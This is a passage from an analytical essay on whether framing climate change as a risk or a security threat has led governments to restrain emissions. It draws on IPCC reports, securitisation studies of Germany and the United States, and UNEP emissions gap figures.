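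It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. The May draft took the sentence on iterative risk management from a summary that governments had approved in Bangkok earlier that month, so delegates did not invent it as a compromise in Valencia. Consensus approval may have favoured wording that all sides could accept, but many scientists and economists already thought about climate change in terms of risk management.

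### What governments took from the reports

Treaties, minutes and laws record how officials described the danger and occasionally where they got a number, but not what those officials would have done if the IPCC had used other words. Governments' use of the same vocabulary as the IPCC is even weaker evidence of its influence, because "risk" was a common term in insurance, finance and disaster planning long before climate scientists adopted it.

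On the convention's goal of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, governments influenced the IPCC more than it influenced them. The First Assessment helped persuade governments to negotiate a treaty, but the 1992 text does not define "dangerous". IPCC authors later devised the "reasons for concern" partly to help governments decide what the word meant.

The 2°C limit was also a political choice. Nordhaus had mentioned a similar figure in the 1970s, and a German advisory council proposed a limit in 1995. European ministers adopted 2°C in 1996, citing the Second Assessment. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, though the IPCC had never recommended any limit.

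The IPCC's influence on the 1.5°C goal is better documented. Small island states had demanded the goal for years. Between 2013 and 2015, negotiators questioned IPCC authors about the Fifth Assessment in formal meetings, and the official report concluded that governments should not regard warming of up to 2°C as safe. Months later, governments put the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement and asked the panel for a special report on it. That report, published in 2018, found that meeting the goal would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

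According to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, the 2018 report gave the lower goal more legitimacy. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait kept that year's climate summit from officially recognising the report, even though governments had approved its summary weeks earlier. In Britain, ministers asked their climate advisers, who recommended net zero emissions by 2050, what the report implied for the national target. Parliament changed the law in 2019. The path from the assessment to a legal target was short and is well documented, though setting a target is not in itself restraint.

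In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure was the low end of a range in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, and the judges held that the state had a duty to protect people from a real risk of dangerous climate change. Risk language helped to bind the government in this case, but it did so through human rights law and independent courts, which many countries lack.

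A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit while keeping a chosen chance of staying below a given temperature. According to the Sixth Assessment, the world could emit 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 300 billion for an 83 per cent chance. At around 40 billion tonnes a year, choosing the smaller budget meant stopping emissions about five years sooner. Scientists can calculate both budgets, but not which odds a government should accept. Britain uses the term "carbon budgets" differently, for legal caps on national emissions over five-year periods. Parliament created these in 2008, five years before the IPCC gave a global budget a prominent place in a summary.

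The panel's vocabulary appears in national risk assessments. The European Environment Agency drew on it for its first assessment of climate risks to Europe in 2024, and British assessments also use the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability. This shows that officials borrowed a method. They use it mostly for adaptation, because a national assessment is about what warming may do to the country, and the country's own emissions cause only a small part of that.

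Company disclosure of climate risk shares terms with the IPCC's reports but owes less to them than readers might assume. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers in 2015 about physical risks from warming and transition risks from the move away from fossil fuels. An international task force built its 2017 recommendations for companies around these two categories. Reisinger and colleagues treat finance as a separate tradition, in which risk can mean a gain as well as a loss. Disclosure also differs in what is at risk, since a coal company that discloses transition risk is warning shareholders that emission cuts may hurt the company.

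### Whether the language understates the danger

Some critics think the panel's caution hides the worst outcomes. Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) says the reports lack criteria for when a key risk becomes a catastrophe. It suggests that IPCC authors may avoid words like catastrophe because they are subjective, or may be "pulling their punches". Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and doubt. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

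The Fourth Assessment's sea-level projections are good evidence for these critics. Its summary gave ranges that together ran from 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. It stated that these ranges left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the published research gave no adequate basis for including it. But a reader who remembered only the top figure would have taken it for the worst case. The ranges effectively counted the part of the danger that scientists understood least as zero. The Sixth Assessment described the possible rise of almost 2 metres separately, so a coastal planner can take it into account.

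The calibrated terms can mislead as well. David Budescu and colleagues found in experiments that people who read IPCC sentences containing "very likely" tended to assume a probability well below 90 per cent. Readers' estimates were more accurate when the sentence also gave the number. Fossil fuel companies and their allies used scientists' open statements of uncertainty to argue for delay.

The record also includes mistakes that overstated the risk. One volume of the Fourth Assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC withdrew in 2010 as poorly founded. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that researchers had too often presented the highest emissions scenario as business as usual, even though it had become increasingly unlikely. If the IPCC spoke more freely of catastrophe, it would probably make more such errors, and opponents of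 climate policy would exploit each one.

Defenders can also point out that the reports have become more alarming as the evidence has changed. In the Sixth Assessment, all five reasons for concern reach high or very high risk at lower temperatures than in the Fifth, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*. Government approval also gives the findings a standing that a blunter report would lack. Once governments have accepted a summary, they all recognise its findings as the factual basis, according to the German news agency report *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

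The critics are right about the 2007 sea-level range, and the case for treating extreme outcomes more clearly is strong. Neither point shows that stronger language would have produced more restraint. Governments already had warnings in 2007, and those that objected most in Valencia seem to have fully understood what the draft implied.

### The dispute over the Seventh Assessment

Governments have been unable to agree since January 2024 on when the next three main reports should appear. The Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, the joint review of progress that informs new pledges, ends at a summit in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes two broad camps of countries, one wanting all three reports before the summit and the other wanting at least one of them later. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Øvrebø (2026) reports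 in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* that governments met again online in December and agreed a budget for 2027, but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

The delegates in Addis Ababa did not get beyond four options for when to publish the reports, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. All four would publish the physical science report by May 2028, so the argument is over when to publish the reports on who gets hurt (impacts) and what to do about emissions (mitigation). Two options would publish both of these before the summit as well, another would delay the mitigation report until February 2029, and the slowest would delay both until the spring and summer of that year.

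India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya are among the governments asking for more time. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Researchers in poorer countries struggle to publish in time, and IPCC work is unpaid. Bomzan adds that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and that the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028. Given those dates, only the physical science report would be ready by then under any of the four options, which slightly weakens the case for moving quickly.

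On the other side, ministers from 35 mostly European and small island countries wrote a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The least developed countries also want the reports in time, so the dispute isn't simply between rich and poor countries. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia proposed keeping to 2028 but giving developing countries more support and avoiding overlapping reviews. The scientists in charge of the reports recommend 2028, and Øvrebø notes that governments routinely followed such advice in earlier cycles.

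Many observers suspect that the large fossil fuel producers want to keep the new findings out of the stocktake. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, had already complained that delegates were questioning, replacing or deleting terms such as "fossil fuels" in working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025). The suspicion is plausible for Saudi Arabia and Russia, but much less so for Kenya. The complaint about unequal participation would be reasonable whoever made it.

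Governments spent three years fighting over a publication date, which suggests they thought the reports made a difference to negotiations. This is indirect evidence that the reports influence what governments say and promise to one another, but not how much coal they burn. Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author who thought a longer cycle would be acceptable, said in Hindustan Times' *Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports* that rich countries had no alternative to rapid emission cuts, and "for that, we don't need another report".

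## Country studies of climate change treated as a security threat

The IPCC leaves governments to decide whether warming threatens anyone's survival, and many now describe it as a threat in their security documents. According to *Climate Change as a Threat to Security*, a comparison by Schultheiß and Künzel (2026) for the environmental group Germanwatch, Mongolia included climate change in its national security strategy in 1998, and Cambodia, Colombia and Sierra Leone soon did the same. The number of such countries rose steadily from 2007. A 2022 study they cite found that more than 80 per cent of the most recent national security strategies mentioned climate change, but this figure can include strategies that give it only one line in a long list of dangers.

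Schultheiß and Künzel read security documents and official statements from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu, and from six international bodies. They sorted passages by who or what the writers thought was in danger. Nation states came up most often and ecosystems least. The writers concentrated on storms, floods and heatwaves, and proposed little for slow sea-level rise or tipping points. They proposed cutting emissions but gave more space to adaptation, defence planning and international cooperation. They paid little attention to structural changes such as reducing dependence on imported energy.

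Security strategies inevitably focus mostly on the state, as Schultheiß and Künzel acknowledge. The strongest language also came from countries with few emissions to restrain. Kenya, Vanuatu and the Philippines called climate change an existential threat or the greatest threat to their security. Vanuatu had good reason to, since Cyclone Pam cost it more than 60 per cent of a year's economic output in 2015, but its emissions are tiny. To learn whether threat language leads to restraint, we need to study large emitters that used it.

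### The Security Council

Britain held the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, by Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues, describes how Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and connected warming with border disputes, migration and energy shortages. China and many developing countries objected that the council was the wrong place for the subject.

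Germany organised the UN Security Council's second debate on climate change in 2011. Its diplomats did not want the council to act directly or to replace the climate treaty talks, according to *The successful securitisation of climate change in Germany* (Wellmann, 2016). The council agreed only on a statement that climate change might worsen existing threats to peace in the long run. From 2017 it mentioned climate change in resolutions on particular conflicts, including those around Lake Chad and in Somalia, Mali and Darfur. Germany and the island state of Nauru founded a group of governments in 2018 to keep the subject on the agenda. The first Trump administration boycotted the group, according to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute.

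Ireland and Niger tried to go further in December 2021 with a resolution on climate and security in general, and 113 countries co-sponsored it. The draft asked the UN secretary-general to make climate-related security risks a central part of conflict prevention and to report on them within two years. Twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

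The Russian ambassador argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the council from the real causes of wars. India objected mainly to the council making decisions about climate change. Every country takes part in the climate convention, while the council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and some of those five are responsible for a large share of past emissions. India also complained that rich countries had not delivered the climate finance they had promised. China made a similar complaint about finance and doubted that the council had the necessary expertise.

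Russia sells oil and gas, but the draft it vetoed would not have limited anyone's emissions or fuel sales. If it had passed, UN officials would have written more reports and considered drought when planning peacekeeping missions. The vote therefore shows that large countries disagree about who should handle climate change, but it did not test whether they would accept costly restraint. The council has not come close to voting on the emission targets that Trombetta once imagined it imposing.

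### Generals, NATO and the EU

Also in April 2007, eleven retired American generals and admirals published *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* through CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing problems such as poverty and weak government more dangerous. One of them, former Marine general Anthony Zinni, argued that Americans would either pay to cut emissions now or face military consequences later, including deaths. Supporters of threat language hope this argument will persuade people to accept the cost of cutting emissions.

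The officers' recommendations were more modest. Three of the five were for the armed forces to include climate change in their planning, use energy more efficiently, and find out which bases were exposed to rising seas and extreme weather. Another was to help poorer countries cope. Only one was for the United States to do more to stabilise the climate, and it did not specify how much emissions should fall or who should pay.

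In its 2022 strategy, NATO called climate change one of the "defining challenges of our time". The alliance aims to lead other organisations in understanding and adapting to its effects on security. It also promised to cut its own emissions by at least 45 per cent by 2030, but this target covers only its headquarters and shared facilities, not its members' armed forces, which burn far more fuel. At their 2025 summit, the allies promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national output by 2035, and did not mention climate change in their declaration.

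The European Union began calling climate change a threat multiplier in 2008, in a paper by its foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, and the European Commission. The EU had required power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions since 2005, so the paper can't explain why that requirement was introduced. The paper may have helped later, when governments were negotiating stricter targets.

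British officials had described climate change as a "risk multiplier" that makes existing tensions worse. Chmutina and colleagues suggest this description might lead to little change because, if climate change does nothing else, the existing ways of dealing with those tensions seem sufficient and the government only needs more of them. They analysed 70 British policy and parliamentary documents and held a day-long discussion with 23 security experts and senior officials. British climate policy began with cutting emissions, and adaptation gained ground after a series of floods and heatwaves.

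However, in 2008, a year after Beckett's debate, Parliament also passed the Climate Change Act, which created a legal duty to cut emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. Supporters of threat language could claim the act as a success. Chmutina and colleagues connect the new target with the government's realisation in 2006 that it would miss an earlier one. Campaigners and opposition parties had also been asking for such a law, so the timing alone doesn't show who deserves the credit.

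Interest among security officials has weakened since then. DGAP thinks the war in Ukraine turned German security policy back to its core military tasks. Chatham House's *Climate security should be a bigger priority at the Munich Security Conference* (2026) criticised that year's conference report for barely mentioning climate change. The subject is also not prominent on the agenda of Germany's new National Security Council, according to Germanwatch's *Klimakrise als Sicherheitsbedrohung* (2025). Chancellor Friedrich Merz nevertheless promised in April 2026 to put climate, peace and security at the centre of Germany's international work, which his government could do without closing any coal plants.

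### The ClimaSec project

The most detailed attempt to connect particular framings with particular policies is ClimaSec, a University of Tübingen project that led to the book *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), by Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann. They compared the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey from the 1990s to 2014, asking who described climate change as a danger, which description became dominant and what policies followed. For Germany, Wellmann identified more than 50 organisations and people who had tried to securitize climate change. She analysed more than 90 parliamentary debates and more than 50 publications, speeches and events that used openly securitizing language, and conducted over 25 interviews.

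The three researchers sorted statements by what the speaker said was in danger and by whether the speaker described a threat or a risk. This gives six types, shown below with invented examples.

| What is in danger | Described as a threat | Described as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| A state or region (territorial) | "Drought is about to start a war on our border." | "Repeated droughts make it more likely that weak states will collapse." |
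| People (individual) | "Millions will starve unless we act now." | "Families on the flood plain are more likely to lose their homes, and should have insurance." |
| The planet (planetary) | "We are destroying the living world on which everyone depends." | "Every further degree raises the chance of passing a tipping point." |

They counted climate change as securitized if presenting it as a security threat led people to see a measure as legitimate when they otherwise would not have. Like Trombetta, they did not require emergency measures.

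*Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*, a project summary published by the DFG, which funded the research, reports results that differ sharply by country. American speakers mostly described climate change as a threat to territory, which led mainly to adaptation in the defence sector. German speakers mostly described it as a danger to individuals, which helped efforts to cut emissions and made climate change a concern of foreign and development policy. In Mexico, milder talk of risks to individuals combined with ordinary environmental politics and contributed to progressive climate policies. In Turkey, nobody succeeded in securitizing climate change, and arguments about rapid growth and energy security helped prevent progressive climate policies.

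If these findings are right, what a speaker says is in danger may matter more than whether the speaker calls climate change a threat or a risk. A government that fears for its borders will protect them, while one that worries about farmers in Africa or the Pacific has more reason to tackle the cause, since its own army and sea walls cannot protect those farmers.

### Did alarm produce Germany's energy policy?

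Germany is the strongest evidence that threat language can lead to costly climate policy. Wellmann describes two waves of alarm. The first began in 1986, when a working group of the German Physical Society warned of a coming "climate catastrophe" and the magazine *Der Spiegel* put a half-submerged Cologne Cathedral on its cover. In 1987 parliament set up a commission on protecting the atmosphere, made up of politicians and experts. By 1990 a government working group was aiming to cut emissions by 25 per cent by 2005. Some critics suspected that the physicists, who included nuclear scientists, and the governing parties were using the issue of climate change to defend nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident.

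The second wave ran from about 2005 to the Copenhagen summit of 2009 and peaked in 2007. That year the government's advisory council on global change, the WBGU, published a widely cited report on climate change as a security risk. The government adopted a target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Wellmann argues that these developments helped make possible the *Energiewende*, Germany's shift from nuclear power and fossil fuels to renewable energy, and that the government could not have justified the shift without the securitization of climate change.

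She makes a good case that alarm about the climate need not put soldiers in charge. Scientists, churches and development charities led the German debate, and the armed forces said that strengthening vulnerable societies was not primarily a military task. Many campaigners also avoided frightening people. The director of one climate group told her, "We do not want to address the human reptile brain, but the cerebrum".

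But several of the most important laws came during a lull in the alarm. Between 1998 and 2005, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed the renewable energy law, raised taxes on fuel and electricity, and agreed to phase out nuclear power. Wellmann found no strong attempts at securitization in the first half of the 2000s and says politicians treated climate change as a technical issue. She explains that campaigners had little reason to sound the alarm because the government was already acting. Her explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the government's sympathy mattered more than public fear. The first wave of alarm may still have helped by changing what voters and young politicians cared about, but the gap of more than ten years makes this very hard to demonstrate.

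Wellmann acknowledges that the final decision to abandon nuclear power followed the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. That decision is poor evidence of climate restraint in any case, because nuclear plants emit almost no carbon dioxide. The renewable energy law is better evidence because households paid for it through their electricity bills for years, though it did not directly require any industry to produce less.

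The government was less willing to accept limits that would have hurt a major industry. Germany blocked stricter EU emission limits for cars in 2013 after its carmakers lobbied against them, only six years after the alarm had peaked. Wellmann also notes that Germany's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 26 per cent between 1990 and 2012. A large part of that fall came in the early 1990s, when factories and power stations in the former East Germany closed for economic reasons.

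The parliamentary debates Wellmann read also weaken the causal claim. Before 2007, politicians mainly cited the danger to strengthen the case for measures they already supported. Afterwards they linked it to specific measures more often, but she concludes that these arguments seldom influenced which measures they chose.

The German debate also may not have been about a threat at all. According to the DFG summary, the dominant theme was danger to individuals. Wellmann writes in her working paper that German speakers emphasised risk more than threat, especially in parliament before 2005 and again after 2009. Each description may fit different years. But under Corry's definitions, which keep risk separate from securitization, much of this debate would count as riskification. Any lasting policy it produced would then be evidence for the risk framing.

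### American security language and its reversal

American politicians and officers said much more plainly that climate change threatened the state. In early 2008 Congress required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its planning, and over the following years the armed forces studied their exposed bases and drew up adaptation plans. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann point out in the *Introduction* to their book that by 2015 the president's National Security Strategy listed climate change among the major threats, alongside terrorism.

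Attempts to limit emissions nationally did much worse. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap them in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, even though Senator John Kerry and a number of retired officers argued for a cap on security grounds. In 2015 the Obama administration issued limits for power plants under the Clean Air Act, an ordinary pollution law, and the Supreme Court suspended them before they took effect. President Biden declared climate change central to national security in 2021, but his main climate law, passed in 2022, relied mostly on subsidies. The ClimaSec finding seems right, and it still held after the project ended. The measures that followed most directly from the security argument were military preparation and adaptation.

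This does not prove that the security argument steered the country away from cutting emissions. The Pentagon can raise a sea wall at a naval base on its own authority, and hardly anyone loses by it, whereas a national emissions cap needed the votes of senators from coal- and oil-producing states. Security language may have succeeded only where it met little resistance. If so, different language would probably have failed in the Senate too.

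Most of the military work was also easy to undo. American forces had led others in anticipating the effects of climate change, but DGAP reports that this work was stalled, reversed or hindered under both Trump presidencies. In March 2025 the Pentagon cancelled research on the effects of climate change along with other social science studies. The administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 doesn't list climate change as a threat and rejects it as a "disastrous" ideology that endangers the United States. Two years earlier, McLaren and Corry had described this pattern of treating climate policy itself as the danger.

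President Trump also declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, and his officials have since used emergency powers to keep coal plants running past their planned closing dates. These are the kind of exceptional measures securitization theory predicts, and they increase emissions.

This record fits Deudney's prediction that alarm would not last, but the change of party could also explain it, and more simply. The same administration has been repealing ordinary climate regulations, which never depended on security arguments, so it would probably have ended the Pentagon's climate work however officials had justified it.

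### Four countries and many differences

Germany and the United States differed in many ways besides how people talked about the climate. Germany had a Green party that entered the national government, partly state-funded research institutes with close ties to ministries, and a public that was already worried. In a survey Wellmann cites, almost half of Germans felt personally threatened by climate change, and 67 per cent wanted their country to lead on climate protection. The United States had a much larger oil and gas industry and no comparable Green party. With only two countries and so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap in policy came from the framing. Wellmann concludes that such conditions matter at least as much as the people who warn of the threat.

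Public opinion is especially hard to separate from framing. Wellmann lists Germans' environmental awareness among the conditions that helped securitization succeed, but adds that it may be a result of earlier securitization. If both are true, we cannot determine from a 2007 survey whether the awareness or the securitization came first.

Mexico and Turkey add less evidence than two extra cases might suggest. Von Lucke (2015) notes that most of those who linked climate change to security came from the global North, especially the United States, Britain and Germany. Mexico passed a general climate law in 2012, but whatever led to the law did not stop President López Obrador, who took office in 2018, from putting large sums into the state oil company and a new refinery. Turkey was growing fast and wanted cheap energy, which would be enough to explain a weak climate policy. Its politicians did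 use security arguments, but these were about energy supply, so a theory that links security language with action on climate change has to specify the kind of security.

The project's definition of success also makes its comparison partly circular. Wellmann calls securitization successful when it justifies or motivates policies that would otherwise have been impossible. ClimaSec included Turkey as a failed case, which helps, but the researchers still had to judge whether each German law would have passed without securitization, which is what the comparison was supposed to find out.

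Their coding also depends on interpretation. Coders must decide whether the word "catastrophe" in a speech signals a threat or a risk, and the project's own accounts of Germany show how far readings can diverge. In *Overheated Security?*, von Lucke (2018) re-examined the United States, Germany and Mexico using a different theory, but his German chapter is not an independent check because it draws partly on Wellmann's material.

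### The Nordic studies

The ClimaSec grid has no category for ordinary politics, so a fuel tax that parliament passes after a routine budget debate fits none of its six types. Researchers of climate adaptation in northern Europe use a scheme that includes this category. In *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics?* (2023), Mathilda Englund and Karina Barquet reviewed Swedish adaptation policy from 2005 to 2022 under the three headings in their title. Rhinard and colleagues used similar categories to compare Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands. Under the Nordic scheme, some of the German laws passed between 1998 and 2005 might well count as ordinary politics, in which case neither threat nor risk language could explain much of why they passed.

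The three countries in the Nordic comparison are also more alike than ClimaSec's four. All are rich parliamentary democracies with capable public administrations. But since officials in all three mostly treated adaptation as a matter of risk, the study cannot show what effect a threat framing would have had in the same conditions.

The similarity is also useful because the three countries have treated their own fossil fuels very differently. Norway has kept licensing new oil and gas fields. Sweden banned the extraction of coal, oil and gas in 2022, which cost it little because it had almost none to extract. In 2024 the Netherlands permanently closed Groningen, one of Europe's largest gas fields, although the remaining gas was worth a great deal of money. The Dutch government gave up that income mainly because extraction had caused earthquakes that damaged thousands of nearby homes.

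## Measurements of the gap between climate pledges, policies and temperature goals

Country studies can compare only a few governments at a time. In its yearly Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up every country's emissions and compares the total with what the temperature goals would allow. This avoids the problem of selecting cases, but it leaves no other case to compare the world with. UNEP published the seventeenth edition in October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the executive summary.

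### How UNEP calculates the gap

UNEP starts with the latest year's emissions. It converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause comparable warming over a century, so that it can add them together. By this measure, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion.

UNEP then compares three kinds of projection. A current-policy scenario estimates future emissions if governments adopt no further policies. Pledge scenarios assume that countries meet their NDCs. One version counts only unconditional promises, and another adds those that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. The third kind is a pathway consistent with a temperature limit, which researchers build with computer models of the economy, energy and land use. Results differ between models, so UNEP reports a middle value and a range.

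The emissions gap for a given year is emissions under the pledge scenario minus emissions under the pathway. The implementation gap is emissions under the current-policy scenario minus emissions under the pledge scenario. Suppose a country has pledged to emit 80 million tonnes in 2035, its current policies would lead to 90 million, and the pathway allows it 50 million. Its implementation gap is 10 million tonnes and its emissions gap is 30 million. The country could close the implementation gap by passing stronger laws or by weakening its pledge to 90 million.

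To estimate warming, UNEP extends each scenario to 2100 and runs it through a climate model many times, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly temperature responds to emissions. For the pledges, it assumes that countries make similar efforts after 2035. Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026) reports the result as a 66 per cent chance of limiting warming to 2.6°C. Warming would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.6°C even if every country met its pledges.

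Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) independently projects warming of 2.7°C in 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The group normally reports median estimates, with warming equally likely to be higher or lower. UNEP's figures would be somewhat lower on that basis, so the two groups' projections differ slightly more than their headline figures do.

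### The gap in 2035

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Keeping all the pledges for 2035 would lower projected warming by only 0.2°C and leave it far above the Paris goal. Most of the projected reduction depends on the net-zero targets, which countries have set for dates between 2040 and 2070, The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports.

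UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot (less than 0.1°C). It now measures the gap against a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which strict cuts begin in 2025. This scenario has a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 18 per cent below 2025 levels by 2030, 45 per cent by 2035 and 69 per cent by 2040. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* gives 2045 for the 45 per cent cut, but UNEP's summary and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) both give 2035.

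The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Applied to the 58.4 billion tonnes emitted in 2025, those percentages equal cuts of about 6.4 to 8.8 billion tonnes.

| | Change from 2025 | Emissions in 2035 | Excess over the lowest-overshoot scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 58.4 | 26.3 |
| Pledges, low estimate of the cut | −11% | 52.0 | 19.9 |
| Pledges, high estimate of the cut | −15% | 49.6 | 17.5 |
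| Below 2°C scenario | −24% | 44.4 | 12.3 |
| Lowest-overshoot scenario | −45% | 32.1 | 0 |

The gap is thus about 18 to 20 billion tonnes. UNEP puts it at 16 billion if all pledges, including the conditional ones, are fully met. The figures probably differ because UNEP compares middle values from sets of model results, while the table applies rounded percentages to a single estimate for 2025. On either calculation, the pledges would achieve at most about a third of the required cut.

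The pathways are also uncertain. The models behind the 45 per cent figure give cuts from 30 to 60 per cent, leaving between 23 and 41 billion tonnes in 2035. Emissions under the pledges would exceed even the upper end by about 9 billion tonnes. For the below 2°C scenario, which has a 66 per cent chance of limiting peak warming to 1.9°C, the cuts range from 9 to 51 per cent. Meeting the pledges would cut emissions slightly more by 2035 than the mildest of these pathways requires, but countries would still have to cut much more afterwards.

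Governments chose the temperature goal themselves, so a gap this large is strong evidence that they have accepted too little restraint to meet it. The lowest-overshoot scenario would require coal-fired electricity to fall by at least 75 per cent by 2035, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), and almost none of it would remain by 2040. Many owners of coal mines and power plants would have to give up profits, and the current pledges don't come close to requiring that.

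The gap cannot show whether governments would have accepted more restraint if they had described the danger differently. Its size also depends on the goal. With the same pledges, UNEP's gap for 2035 is 6 billion tonnes when measured against the below 2°C scenario, instead of 16 billion. Saying that the risk framing failed by 16 billion tonnes would therefore partly be a judgement about the choice of goal.

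Another reason the gap is a poor measure of restraint is that cheap solar panels narrow it without anyone showing restraint. A small country that taxes its own refineries heavily may also show great restraint and hardly change global emissions.

The same caution applies to yearly emissions, which can fall without anyone choosing to burn less fossil fuel. UNEP estimated that the world total fell by about 0.1 billion tonnes in 2025, but emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief. Lower emissions from land use offset this rise, partly because wildfires released less carbon than in the exceptional 2024 season.

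Growth in global emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year after that, but emissions have yet to show a lasting fall. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### How accounting changes the figures

UNEP's warming projections can change from one year to the next for reasons other than policy. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered projected warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and under pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to a new method of calculation and expected the coming American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C, so it concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

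A year later the projection for pledges was back up to 2.6°C, which more or less erased the improvement announced in 2025. UNEP attributed the change to the formal American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Pledges submitted since the previous report made a negligible difference, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

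The American withdrawal also made the implementation gap look smaller. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with projections based on current American policies. The Mail & Guardian reports that without this change, policies would have moved little closer to pledges overall.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States had pledged to emit 3 billion tonnes in 2035 but was heading for 5 billion, while all other countries had pledged 46 billion and were heading for 48 billion. Pledges would total 49 billion tonnes and emissions under current policies 53 billion, so the implementation gap would be 4 billion. If UNEP then replaced the American pledge with the 5 billion expected under current policies, the pledge total would rise to 51 billion and the implementation gap would shrink to 2 billion, with no change in any country's actual emissions. The emissions gap would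 grow by 2 billion because it is measured from the pledge total to the level consistent with a temperature goal.

The Trump administration and Congress repealed most of the climate measures in the 2022 law and rolled back rules on power plants, vehicles and methane. UNEP expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies. Anne Olhoff, the lead author of the UNEP report, told the Associated Press that the reversal would probably add 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century. The US government said it did not endorse the analysis.

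The largest accounting change in 2026 was to the 1.5°C scenario used to measure the gap. The scenario in the 2025 edition assumed that countries had started cutting emissions in 2020, which they had not. Against that scenario, the 2035 gap would now be 25 billion tonnes. The new scenario starts in 2025 and allows more warming along the way, which reduces the gap to 16 billion tonnes. UNEP shows both figures in the same chart, but someone who compared only the headline numbers would see the gap shrink by more than a third because the old target had become impossible.

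The size of a pledged cut also depends on the starting year. The secretariat of the UN climate convention found in October 2026 that pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 per cent with the conditional parts, The Tribune reports. UNEP's estimate is 11 to 15 per cent, but UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019, so the same level in 2035 counts as a larger cut.

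### Planning to pass 1.5°C

UNEP had already abandoned the old scenario in a separate report on overshoot, published on 2 September 2026. According to Eos, this was the first time UNEP had called staying below 1.5°C impossible, having previously called it unlikely. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above", meaning that the world would pass 1.5°C and then lower the temperature by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

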